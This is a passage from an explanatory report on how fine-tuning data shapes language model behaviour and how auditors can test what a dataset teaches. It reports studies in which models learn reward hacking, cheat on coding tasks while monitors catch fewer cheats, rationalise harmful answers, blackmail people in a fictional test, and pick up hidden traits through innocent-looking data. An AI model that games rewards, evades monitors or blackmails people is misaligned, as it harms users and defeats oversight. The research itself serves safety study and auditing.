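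The effect looked easy to reverse at first. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code for 35 steps of four examples each, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. The paper gives the number of examples needed as 120 in one place and 200 in another, but both are far fewer than the 6,000 that caused the problem. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing misaligned answers to 0.5%, though that model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good examples seem to have stopped the bad conduct from spreading beyond code without undoing what the model had learned about code.

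In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Just 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model then resisted further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, they report, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and bad advice could misalign the model again. Their detailed results support the renewed misalignment more clearly than the loss of rapid recovery, and come from one model, but they suggest that the number of examples needed, whether 40 or 120, may depend as much on the format of the answers as on their content.

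Larger amounts of good data didn't remove all of the misalignment. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good chats, Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions that asked for a Python string, compared with none from the original model. That rate is low, but a standard test would have missed the misalignment.

### How the training context affects the spread

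These hidden effects depend on whether a later prompt resembles the training prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this by varying the system prompt, the instructions placed before a user's message. They trained two small models on four behaviours, such as mentioning goblins or flattering the user, with a separate fine-tuned model for each combination of model, behaviour and 15 system prompts, or 120 in total. They defined narrowness as the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts. A model that mentions goblins in 90% of answers under its training prompt and 30% under the others would have a narrowness of 60 points.

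The researchers also measured how far each system prompt moved the untrained model's internal state, compared with adding no system prompt. Larger shifts tended to go with narrower learned behaviour (correlation 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B). They propose that every role a model plays draws on a shared default character, so training close to that character changes all the roles, while training under an unusual role mostly affects that role.

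A correlation could have other causes, so they also tested the cause directly. They first trained a model with a "playful" system prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would by default, then taught it the behaviours under the same prompt. Narrowness fell from 26.0 to 5.6 points for flattery and from 18.5 to about zero for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). For goblins it fell only from 61.9 to 51.3, so closeness to the default character isn't the only influence.

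Example answers written under a plain assistant prompt are therefore likely to affect the model everywhere, which is useful for teaching honesty but a problem for a style intended for one product. Zhao and colleagues limited the spread by adding a penalty for changing the model's answers under a reference prompt. In reinforcement learning, the penalty cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, while accuracy still improved.

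Using only a special prompt during training is a less reliable way to contain bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues tried to tie the behaviour to one system prompt by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. Misaligned answers became rare when the model had no system prompt, but they returned under innocent prompts, including an instruction to be truth-seeking. In a related test, the model was trained on wrong trivia answers. Under its training prompt, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers and 11.6% if it had written them itself.

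### What answers from another model cost

Who writes the training answers also affects a model's abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy tested this with the animal-welfare and self-preservation sets they had used to test whether reasons matter. GPT-4.1 wrote the first version of every answer. Then either GPT-4.1 or the model being trained, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen, rewrote it to make the reasons more explicit. The researchers measured ability with GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

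The untrained model answered about 73% of these correctly. Training on its own rewrites reduced this to 67% with the animal-welfare set and 69% with the self-preservation set, and rewrites by a larger Qwen model had much the same effect. Rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 reduced it to between 57% and 60%. But GPT-4.1's rewrites taught both traits more strongly than the model's own did. Scores on a general knowledge test did not clearly differ by which model wrote the rewrites, so the extra loss may be limited to some kinds of reasoning.

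The stronger trait and the greater loss probably occur together because SFT changes a model most at tokens it assigns low probability, and another model's answers contain more of these tokens. Some of these tokens carry the new behaviour, while others only reflect a different way of reasoning.

De la Fuente and Conmy found a way to reduce this side effect in a larger experiment. They trained Qwen 3 32B on about 10,000 answers that Claude had written from the constitution with Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They measured misconduct as the average rate of two harmful actions in tests with an email agent.

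| Training data | GPQA questions correct | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
| Claude's answers | 48% | About 2% |
| The model's own answers on the same theme | 61% | 12% |
| Claude's answers, mixed from the start with the model's own general answers | 69% | 4% |
| Claude's answers first, the model's own general answers later | 71% | 41% |

Mixing in only 2,956 of the model's own answers to prompts unrelated to the trait preserved nearly all of the model's accuracy. General answers written by Claude Sonnet didn't help, which suggests that the benefit came from the model's own way of reasoning rather than the extra practice. Ignoring the 5% of Claude's tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability also raised accuracy, to 63%, with misconduct at 4%.

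Part of the lost accuracy came from models that never produced a final answer, and allowing longer answers didn't fix this. These models were also less accurate than the original model on the questions they finished. The experiment used only model-written answers, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by training on human demonstrations, though these also differ from what a model would write.

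### Does the behaviour survive later training?

The last row of the table shows a second problem. When the model was trained on its own answers after the trait training, its accuracy recovered but its good conduct disappeared. That row comes from a separate run, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but a dedicated test found the same pattern. De la Fuente and Conmy took two Qwen models released by Li and colleagues, one trained on examples alone and the other on documents and then examples, and continued training them on general answers that did not encourage misconduct. At its worst point, the model trained on examples alone had lost 88% of its improvement in conduct, while the one also trained on documents had lost 39%. They ran this test once, so the gap is only a rough estimate.

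Kutasov and colleagues had a better result with Claude. They trained versions of a small Claude model on documents about the constitution, then trained some of those versions on carefully written chats, before applying reinforcement learning. These versions kept their advantage over a baseline, and their conduct continued to improve. But the reinforcement learning tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, so they pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when cheating is rewarded.

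Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this harder case. They taught OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b a constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. They trained it on documents, then on examples, then through reinforcement learning with a judge that checked answers against the constitution. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

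In one experiment, researchers rewarded gpt-oss-20b and versions of it trained on the constitution for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of new requests of this kind, up from 8%, while the constitution-trained versions did so for 60%. After 120 steps there was little difference. The rate still reached 65% when researchers continued to reward following the constitution on some of the other prompts. A version whose constitution had no rule against harm learned the behaviour just as slowly, so the rule didn't cause the delay.

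The constitution did change how the models reasoned. In 92% of their harmful answers, the trained versions first argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because an improvised blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did this in 34% of its harmful answers. A second experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks. The trained versions also learned to cheat, and models monitoring them caught fewer of their cheats than of the original's. Some effects of the earlier training lasted, since the trained versions still cheated less than the original on written tasks that didn't resemble the coding ones.

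Khursheed and colleagues also found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference, which seems to contradict the case for teaching reasons. But one constitution justified avoiding harm on the grounds that it benefits American AI, and another said only that the rules were binding because the constitution assigned them. Neither reason is much like the ethical reasoning in Anthropic's advice set.

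The results probably differ mainly because the later training rewarded different things. The Claude model's later training further encouraged harmlessness, the Qwen models' encouraged neither harmlessness nor harm, and gpt-oss-20b's rewarded specific violations. The studies also used different models, amounts of data and training methods, so we can't tell from them how much each factor contributes. Developers can't assume that a late stage is neutral just because its examples look harmless. It is safer to mix examples of the desired behaviour into that stage, or at least to repeat the conduct tests afterwards.

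### Are preferences more durable?

None of these experiments trained the same behaviour separately from demonstrations and from preference pairs, then put both versions through the same later training. They therefore can't show which method's effects last longer.

Some indirect evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared the ordinary GPT-4o with a version that OpenAI had trained, using a reward model, to answer every request. Supervised fine-tuning on wrong answers misaligned both to a similar degree, so the ordinary model's safety training gave it little protection. When they instead used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers from o3-mini, a reasoning model, the version with safety training ended up less misaligned than the one without. Khursheed and colleagues also cite work in which models that had learned beneficial traits through reinforcement learning resisted harmful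 fine-tuning better than a baseline trained with the same amount of compute.

Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, which may matter more for durability than whether the reward comes from preferences. If so, the effects of DPO on pairs written by other models might last no longer than those of SFT. A fair comparison would train a behaviour to the same strength with each method, using answers from the same source, and measure it again after identical later training.

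## How can an auditor find out what a dataset teaches?

Side effects like these give developers a reason to check a dataset before using it. An auditor can read the data, or train models on it and test them. Reading shows what a dataset contains, where it came from and whether it follows a written policy. It is much less reliable for predicting how a model will behave after training.

### Reading everything, or reading a sample

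One person can read an entire small dataset. Four tokens of English make about three words, so LIMA's 750,000 tokens are roughly 560,000 words. The table uses a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

| Set | Words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| PALMS, 80 demonstrations | About 20,000 | 1.4 hours |
| LIMA, 1,000 demonstrations | About 560,000 | 39 hours |
| 100,000 preference pairs, two 200-word answers each | 40 million | 2,800 hours |

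Checking is slower than reading because the auditor has to verify facts and compare each answer with the policy. If checking takes three times as long, one person needs about three weeks to check LIMA and four years to check the preference pairs.

For a large set, an auditor therefore has to read a sample. Suppose a share p of the pairs is defective. The chance that n randomly drawn pairs include no defects is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest share of defects that a clean sample leaves plausible:

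(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

An auditor who finds no defects in 300 random pairs can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of the set is defective. This limit comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 (−ln 0.05 is 2.996) by the number of pairs read. In a set of 100,000 pairs, up to 1,000 could still be defective. Reading 300 pairs takes about eight hours, and lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 pairs and 83 hours.

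A limit of 1% isn't very reassuring, because in Baines and colleagues' dispatcher experiment, contrary examples made up only 2% of the set and still overturned most of what the documents had taught. The calculation also assumes that readers notice every defect. If they notice 70%, the limit rises to 1.4%. When a sample does contain defects, the estimate is rough. Three bad pairs in a sample of 300 are consistent with anything from about 200 to 2,900 in the whole set.

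An auditor also learns little about rare kinds of prompt from a simple random sample. If 1% of the pairs concern dangerous requests, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, too few to judge how the set handles such requests. The auditor can instead divide the set by topic or source and draw a separate sample from each part.

### Checking a small set by hand

Reading the whole set removes sampling error, but readers still make mistakes. The auditor first needs a written policy, such as the positions behind PALMS, and should record which parts each example follows or breaks. Two people should do this independently, because their disagreements reveal unclear rules and defects that one of them missed.

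The plain rate of agreement is a poor measure when defects are rare. Suppose two readers each flag 50 of 1,000 examples, and 20 of these are the same. They agree on 940 examples, or 94%, but two people who each flagged 5% at random would agree on 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095, or 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A value this low suggests that the policy is ambiguous or that the readers are missing a lot.

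An auditor can also use the overlap to estimate how many defects both readers missed. The second reader caught 20 of the first reader's 50 defects, or 40%. If the second reader caught 40% of all defects, that reader's own 50 flags imply a total of about 125. The two readers found 80 between them, so they missed about 45. This assumes that every flag is correct and that the readers miss defects independently. Some defects are hard for everyone to see, so the true number could well be higher.

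The auditor next maps coverage by listing the situations the assistant will meet and counting the examples for each, including those where the right answer is to refuse, ask a question or admit uncertainty. Small counts matter, since six formatting examples visibly changed what LIMA could do. The map should also list features the examples share by accident, such as length or opening words, because even an irrelevant opening sentence made de la Fuente and Conmy's models box far more of their answers.

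The auditor also has to find out who or what wrote each example and whether the developer may use it. LIMA draws on three websites, an existing dataset and its researchers' own writing, and each source can have different terms of use. Answers from public forums may contain personal details. If a model wrote the answers, the auditor should find out which model and what instructions it had, because both can affect the trained model in ways that aren't visible in the text.

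### Retraining without chosen examples

An auditor can read the dataset to form guesses about what particular examples do, then test those guesses by retraining. The auditor trains one model on the full set and another on the set without, say, its refusals, then runs the same tests on both.

Retraining a model with groups of examples removed is practical when the set is small. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 28 to 42 minutes to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model on a single processor, and 94 to 123 minutes to fine-tune a 12-billion-parameter one. An auditor who removes ten groups of examples in turn, training three times on each reduced set and three times on the full set, needs 33 runs. At the speed of the 14-billion-parameter model, these take roughly 15 to 23 hours.

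Removing examples also makes the set smaller, which can change behaviour by itself. The auditor therefore needs a control that removes the same number of examples at random.

Chance affects the results too. The random seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any added parameters, so two runs on the same data with different seeds produce different models. If the rate of some behaviour has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between runs, then with three runs per version, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 4 × √(2/3), or 3.3 points. With so few runs, chance is an unlikely explanation only if the difference is at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 9 points. Ten runs per version would lower this threshold to about 4 points.

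De la Fuente and Conmy used three seeds for their main comparisons. That is plenty to detect an effect as large as the one on boxing, but it may not be enough to detect a subtle one. For their self-preservation test, they also measured how much the evaluation itself varied.

When a model wrote the examples, the seed used to generate them also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the generation seed affected their results much more than the training seed did. An audit of one generated set may therefore not apply to another set generated the same way with a different seed.

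With preference pairs, an auditor can also swap the chosen and rejected labels. Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* studied a harmful behaviour that emerged in Olmo 2 models during DPO. The researchers ranked the training pairs by how strongly they seemed connected to the behaviour, removed the top 30,000 or swapped their labels, and repeated DPO. If a ranking is right, swapping should reduce the behaviour more than removal does, because it trains the model against the behaviour.

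### What preference labels reward

A preference label usually comes without a reason, so someone can read every pair and still not know why the annotators chose as they did. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, use a language model to turn labels into written principles:

1. For each pair, the model suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer.
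2. Software groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, chosen at random.
4. The model applies each principle to the pairs, voting for one of the answers or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The software drops principles that don't help to predict the labels or that apply to less than 10% of pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones.

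An auditor can check the extracted principles by putting them in a model's prompt and having it label new pairs. Findeis and colleagues extracted principles from 65 human judgements and tested them on another 65. The model agreed with the annotators about as often as it had without the principles. This is weak evidence that the principles were right, because the model already shared most of the annotators' preferences.

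A harder test reversed every label. The model agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without principles and 66% with the extracted principles. On a larger version with 324 pairs for each stage, the figures were 34% and 61%. The method can evidently recover preferences that a model doesn't share, but about a third of the choices remained unexplained. It also needs a capable model, since GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance when given principles written by GPT-4o. Several lists of principles may fit the same labels, so an auditor should treat each list as a hypothesis.

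Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, look for measurable features instead. They convert both answers in a pair into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder then breaks the difference into 32 possible features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads examples with high values of a feature and describes it, for example as using emojis. The researchers keep a description only if it helps another model predict where the feature occurs. Finally, they estimate how much each feature changes the chance of winning, using

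P(A preferred) = σ( α + βz + γℓ )

where z is the value of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and α, β and γ are fitted constants. Including ℓ prevents a feature from looking important just because it goes with longer answers.

The features' accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pair in which answer A won gets a higher score than one in which it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 over seven datasets, compared with 0.766 for an ordinary reward model, so they achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They also matched 60% of the reasons annotators wrote for their choices, compared with 33% for features that were inactive in the same pairs.

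The table lists some of the preferences they found. LMArena is the public site formerly called Chatbot Arena. PRISM and Community Alignment are collections of judgements on conversations about values.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in its win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
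| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

HH-RLHF and LMArena thus give conflicting signals about refusing, and a developer who mixed them might not notice. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, the safety score on a test of reward models rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance.

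The first half of the method needs no labels, so a developer can use it to check whether the answers differ in the ways that matter before paying for labels. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they differed more in content.

These tools miss a lot. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, because the numbers that represent an answer's meaning are unlikely to reflect whether it is correct. Their method therefore can't detect a preference for wrong answers to maths problems. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model name the main ways in which options differ. These dimensions covered 14% to 17% of the variation for moral dilemmas, films and wines, but only about 6%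 for language models' answers.

An auditor also can't tell what a model learns from the labels just by knowing what they reward. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small added component on UltraFeedback that could only strengthen or weaken features inside a fixed Gemma model. They switched off groups of features and measured how much worse the model fitted the preferences. On average, a feature for style or layout mattered 37 times as much as one for honesty, safety or ethics in a 2-billion-parameter model, and about six times as much in a 9-billion-parameter one. An auditor who read only the scoring instructions would not expect this, because UltraFeedback's labels came from scores for truthfulness and honesty, among other things. However, the larger model could no longer solve any school maths problems after this training, and ordinary preference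 training may not rely on style to the same extent.

### Estimating the influence of one example

Retraining without each example in turn would take 1,000 runs for a set the size of LIMA. Influence functions estimate the results from a single trained model. For a training example z and a test answer q, the score is

I(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here g(z) and g(q) are the gradients for the two texts, which list how quickly the loss on each text changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average training loss, or how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move. Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the predicted rise in the loss on q if z were left out of training. A positive score therefore means that z made q more probable.

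For example, a model might have two parameters, with g(q) = (1, 2), g(z) = (3, 1) and curvatures of 1 and 10. Multiplying by H⁻¹ divides the entries of g(z) by 1 and 10, giving (3, 0.1). The score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 0.1 = 3.2, so in a set of 1,000 examples, removing z should raise the loss on q by 0.0032. The second parameter contributes little because the rest of the data constrain it tightly.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so software has to approximate it. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) reviews other known errors in the formula. The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss, but developers usually stop sooner. It also describes a model retrained from its final parameters, whereas a real test would start again from the base model.

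Adding up the scores of individual examples can also misjudge the effect of a group. If 20 examples show the same behaviour, removing any one may change nothing, although removing all 20 would. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) warns about this redundancy and adds that a score might not predict how large the change will be. The researchers checked their scores by training 270 models with different groups of data removed, which was feasible only because each model had just 67 million parameters.

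In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether high-scoring examples are relevant. They trained some models on a full pretraining corpus and others on the same corpus with every sentence containing a certain grammatical pattern removed. For test sentences that only the full-corpus model handled correctly, they checked what share of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the pattern. The best result was 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which a simple keyword search found every time. For facts about the world, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both things the fact connects.

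Many of the other high-scoring sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". The researchers used small models, one training seed and pretraining data, so the percentages may differ for fine-tuning. But the percentages are low enough that an auditor should use influence scores to choose examples for closer study, not as proof of what caused a behaviour.

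### When removing examples changes nothing

Other methods can do better when the harmful content is visible. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chats. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment. They ranked the examples in several ways, removed the top half and retrained.

| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Risky examples among them | Misaligned answers after retraining |
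|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| At random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| Influence functions | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| A classifier that uses the model's internal state | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| A language model that read each example | 5,837 | 0% |

The language model easily outperformed the other methods here, because bad financial advice is recognisable and only those examples caused the misalignment. Rosser and Lee then tried the same methods on ordinary behaviours that a model acquires in post-training. They fine-tuned an Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 examples from Dolci Think SFT and looked at seven behaviours, including refusals, bold type and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible.

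Refusal was the only behaviour that targeted removal reliably reduced more than random removal did. Removing 10% of the set didn't make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, even though only about 0.2% of the examples combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings". Removing all bold formatting from the training text didn't change how often the model used bold.

Training on coding problems alone produced most of the same behaviours, which helps to explain these failures. Olmo 3 had already been trained on instruction-following data before this stage, so any chat-like training may bring out a whole assistant character that it had already learned. Refusal did not appear after training on code, but it returned when Rosser and Lee added back the examples they had identified, so unlike the other behaviours, it seems to depend on specific examples. These results are rough because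 their fine-tuned model only approximated the real one and gave usable answers only about half the time.

Engels and Nanda (2026), in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, found that replacing answers in a dataset can prevent unwanted behaviour when removing them does not. They trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the Olmo data. When a larger Gemini model had written the answers, the trained model sometimes refused to believe that the year was 2026, and it blackmailed people in a fictional test. It did neither when trained on the answers used to train Olmo.

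Each trait was traced to a small group of prompts. For blackmail, these were 540 prompts that led to role-play, and for date confusion, 734 that led to mentions of dates. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts altogether had almost no effect. Apparently, the other Gemini answers contained enough of the same tendencies to produce the trait anyway.

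Engels and Nanda considered seven explanations, including mild examples that filters miss and a general character that the model infers from all the data, but could not settle on one. Their results still matter for auditing a small set, because if one person or model wrote all of it, removing the suspicious examples may leave the same tendency in the rest. A better check is to have someone else answer the prompts from those examples and then retrain the model.

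### Traits that reading may not reveal

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a more extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except numbers and separators, then trained a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal. The training text never mentions cats, so an auditor reading it would find no example to object to.

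Nief and colleagues found that this effect is fragile. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the model's own unchanged. The effect was strongest with a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training and in 13% with no system prompt.

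An audit could therefore miss such a trait if it used a different fine-tuning method or system prompt from the developer's. Other hidden traits seem to depend on less specific conditions. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that models trained on an agent's transcripts were still more misaligned than normal after researchers filtered out all its harmful actions. Generating harmless transcripts from the start worked better. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) suggests that the mix of prompts left after filtering may transmit the trait, even if every remaining example passes inspection.

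Automated checks can completely miss what a harmless-looking dataset teaches. Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 8,747 such examples, after which it named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader 98% of the time, up from 9%. A keyword search and a check by GPT-4o had flagged nothing. The researchers' own method simulates training by taking the average internal state that the dataset produces and adding it to the original model. It predicted a rise to only 22%. For another dataset, meant to encourage a preference for New York, it predicted a rise from 76% to 83%, but the real rate fell to 3%.

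Knowing where a dataset came from helps an auditor find out what it teaches. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) compared the wording of a suspect dataset with clean answers to find the topic of a hidden bias. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 when they knew which model had written the data and 0.46 when they didn't.

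The problem also arises with ordinary-looking data, not just random numbers or deliberate tricks. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out after release to have made the model less honest. The paper also presents thousands of small sets, each with about 150 ordinary-looking demonstrations, that cause some unrelated behaviour in a model trained on them. Machine learning researchers who read 64 of these sets predicted a side effect correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

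Ye and colleagues searched for sets with surprising effects, so people should do better on typical ones. Still, a person can read 150 examples in an afternoon, so the readers' difficulty had little to do with the amount of text. An auditor should also ask a strong model what side effects it expects, which takes almost no effort and helps to decide which tests to run first.

### Claims that need tests of the trained model

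An auditor who has only the dataset can support claims about its contents, but would also need access to the base model and the training recipe to support claims about a model's behaviour.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Every example follows the policy | Two independent readers of the whole set |
| At most 1% of pairs have a visible defect | 300 clean pairs drawn at random |
| Annotators favoured a certain kind of answer | Analysis of the labels, checked on new pairs |
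| Certain examples cause a behaviour | Retraining with them removed and with their answers replaced, over several seeds |
| The behaviour carries over to new situations | Tests of the trained model in those situations |
| Training has no harmful side effects | Broad tests of the trained model, which can only limit the likely rate |

The tests should use the developer's own base model, fine-tuning method and system prompt. Some questions should use the same format as the training examples, because the misalignment that Dubiński and colleagues found often appeared only in that format. The auditor should also run the tests on the base model and, if the dataset extends an existing assistant, on that assistant before the new training, to identify behaviour that didn't come from the dataset.

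The rule of three applies to these tests too. If a model behaves well in 300 independent trials, its true failure rate in such situations could still be 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. The rule doesn't cover situations the tests leave out.

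## What should the record of an example set contain?

An auditor can't tell from an example set's text which model drafted an answer, what instructions the writer had, or which checkpoint (a saved version of a model) the developer trained on the set. The developer knows these things while making the set and can easily record them then, but a year later it may be impossible to reconstruct them.

Researchers have proposed standard formats for dataset records since 2018. These formats mostly cover where the data came from and what it contains. The record of a set meant to shape behaviour should contain more, above all the policy that the set's answers should follow.

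### The main documentation formats

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those that list an electronic component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. The dataset's makers write prose answers to questions about its motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The final version of the format was published in 2021. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), the answers already cover some of what a security review needs, and a few extra questions would supply the rest.

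Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language data in 2018 and later revised them. A data statement records why the makers chose the texts, which variety of a language the texts use, who the speakers and annotators were, and in what situation people spoke or wrote. For an example set, this would show whose English, and often whose manners, the model is learning. Google researchers introduced Data Cards in 2022 as structured summaries of datasets for readers with different needs and expertise.

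People have to read these documents one at a time, which is impractical when a developer combines hundreds of datasets. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, puts the record in a file that software can read. The current version, 1.1, requires basic facts such as the dataset's name, creator, licence and publication date, and a description of its files (MLCommons, *Croissant Format Specification*, 2026). It also added standard ways to record provenance and conditions of use. A developer can now link every label to the person who gave it, along with that person's age and gender.

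MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) sets out version 1.0 of a separate vocabulary for responsible AI, with fields for the annotation procedure, annotator demographics, labels per item, disagreement, labelling software, known biases and maintenance plans. MLCommons compared Data Cards and several other formats when designing the vocabulary.

More than 800,000 datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, carry Croissant metadata, according to the Open Data Institute. This is only weak evidence of how well their makers documented them. According to the 2026 hosting guidelines of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, hosting sites automatically fill in only the basic fields, and authors must add the responsible-AI fields themselves.

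NeurIPS made some of those fields compulsory for dataset papers in 2026, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*. Authors must describe limitations, biases and source datasets, and declare any synthetic data. They should also include the annotators' instructions and, where available, agreement scores. Papers that omit the fields can be rejected. However, reviewers check that the information is present, which is easier than checking that it is correct.

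### What behaviour-shaping examples need as well

None of these formats was designed around a written policy for a model's behaviour. The responsible-AI vocabulary has no field for the policy an example serves or for the model trained on it, though a developer can add columns for both. A full record would include the following.

| What to record | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|
| The written policy, and the part of it each example serves | Judge each answer and count the examples for each rule |
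| Who wrote and approved the policy and the answers | See whose judgement the set reflects, and ask them about it |
| Instructions to writers | Tell a writer's mistake from a bad instruction |
| Any model used in drafting, with its prompt and random seed | Look for habits the model may have passed on |
| Source and licence of each example | Check that the developer may use it |
| Revision history, with reasons | Find which change altered the model's behaviour |
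| A hash of the file | Confirm that two people have the same version |
| Base model, training settings, system prompt and other training data | Repeat the training |
| The resulting checkpoint and its test results | Connect claims about behaviour to a particular set |

The drafting steps are easy to lose. Most of the effect of Anthropic's advice set came from a step in which Claude rewrote each answer against the constitution, but a reader couldn't tell from the finished examples alone that this step had happened.

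The revision history should also include the number of versions the developer tried, because picking the best of many on the same test questions inflates the chosen version's score.

MLCommons strongly recommends recording a hash for every file in a versioned dataset. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file's contents. With SHA-256, a standard method, the string has 64 characters and changes completely if a single comma in the file changes. One example in the MLCommons specification has only 32 characters in its SHA-256 field, so auditors should recompute the hash instead of just checking that the field is filled in.

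The developer should record the hashes of the dataset and the resulting checkpoint in the log of each training run, and include the checkpoint's hash in the test report. Otherwise an auditor might approve the third version of a set when the released model was trained on the second. A matching hash proves that two files are identical, but not that the developer trained on them. For that, the auditor has to trust the log or repeat the training and see whether it produces a similar model.

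### What to add for preference data

A preference label depends on who gave it and what they were asked to do. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) documents this well for Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements on value-related conversations. Its 3,603 annotators were in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and their set hourly rates ranged from $28 to $90, depending on education and country. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. No one completed more than 249 conversations, so readers can see that a few prolific people did not dominate the data.

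The paper also includes the instructions, which asked annotators to follow their own opinion and not an external rubric. Disagreement between annotators therefore reflects differences of opinion. In a set labelled against a fixed policy, it may instead mean that someone made a mistake, and a reader needs the instructions to tell the two cases apart.

The record should separately list agreement among people, among models, and between people and models, because models can agree with each other when they share a bias. *TaP* (2025) gives 60% to 75% as the usual range of agreement for human preference labels and reports nearly 80% among its own human annotators, on 300 samples. Agreement between the models it used as annotators was above 90%.

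*Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports agreement of 0.268 and 0.389 for two human-labelled datasets. These figures can't be compared directly with TaP's percentages because they use a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. If the developer publishes the individual labels, readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

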